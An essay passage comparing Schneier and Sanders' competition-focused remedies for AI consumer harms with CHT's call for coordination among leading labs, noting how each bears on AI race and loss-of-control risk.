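Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, also used social media as a warning about AI. Their March 2024 essay in Schneier on Security, *AI and the Evolution of Social Media*, names five features that made the platforms harmful: advertising, surveillance, the viral spread of falsehoods, lock-in and monopoly. They agree with CHT that governments left social media alone for too long and that it is not too late to regulate AI. But they attribute the harm mainly to how the companies make money and how hard it is for users to leave.

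Schneier and Sanders therefore want more competition. They call antitrust law the government's strongest power over technology companies, and propose rules that let users take their data to a rival. They would also restrict advertising in AI products and have governments build their own AI tools without a profit motive. CHT's supporters ask the government to let leading companies coordinate, whereas Schneier and Sanders want the government to stop those companies from dominating the market.

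Schneier and Sanders have forecast consumer harm at least as well as CHT has. They predicted that companies would put ads in chatbots, that people might struggle to tell a good recommendation from a paid one, and that a user's history with an assistant would make it hard to leave. OpenAI began testing ads less than two years later. Schneier and Sanders based these predictions on business models, without predicting what AI would do to whole societies.

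None of their five features concerns loss of control, however, and some of their remedies could make it more likely. They praised the spread of AI models that anyone can download, which no company can recall if they prove dangerous. In most of the models of an AI race, more competitors also increase the risk. A public laboratory would have no shareholders to satisfy, but it could still race against one in another country.

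The two sets of remedies conflict only if a government applies them to the same activity. A government could make companies compete for users by requiring them to hand over a user's chat history when the user asks, while supervising an agreement among the companies on how fast they automate AI research. Regulators would then need to watch for companies that used the talks about research to fix the terms of their products.
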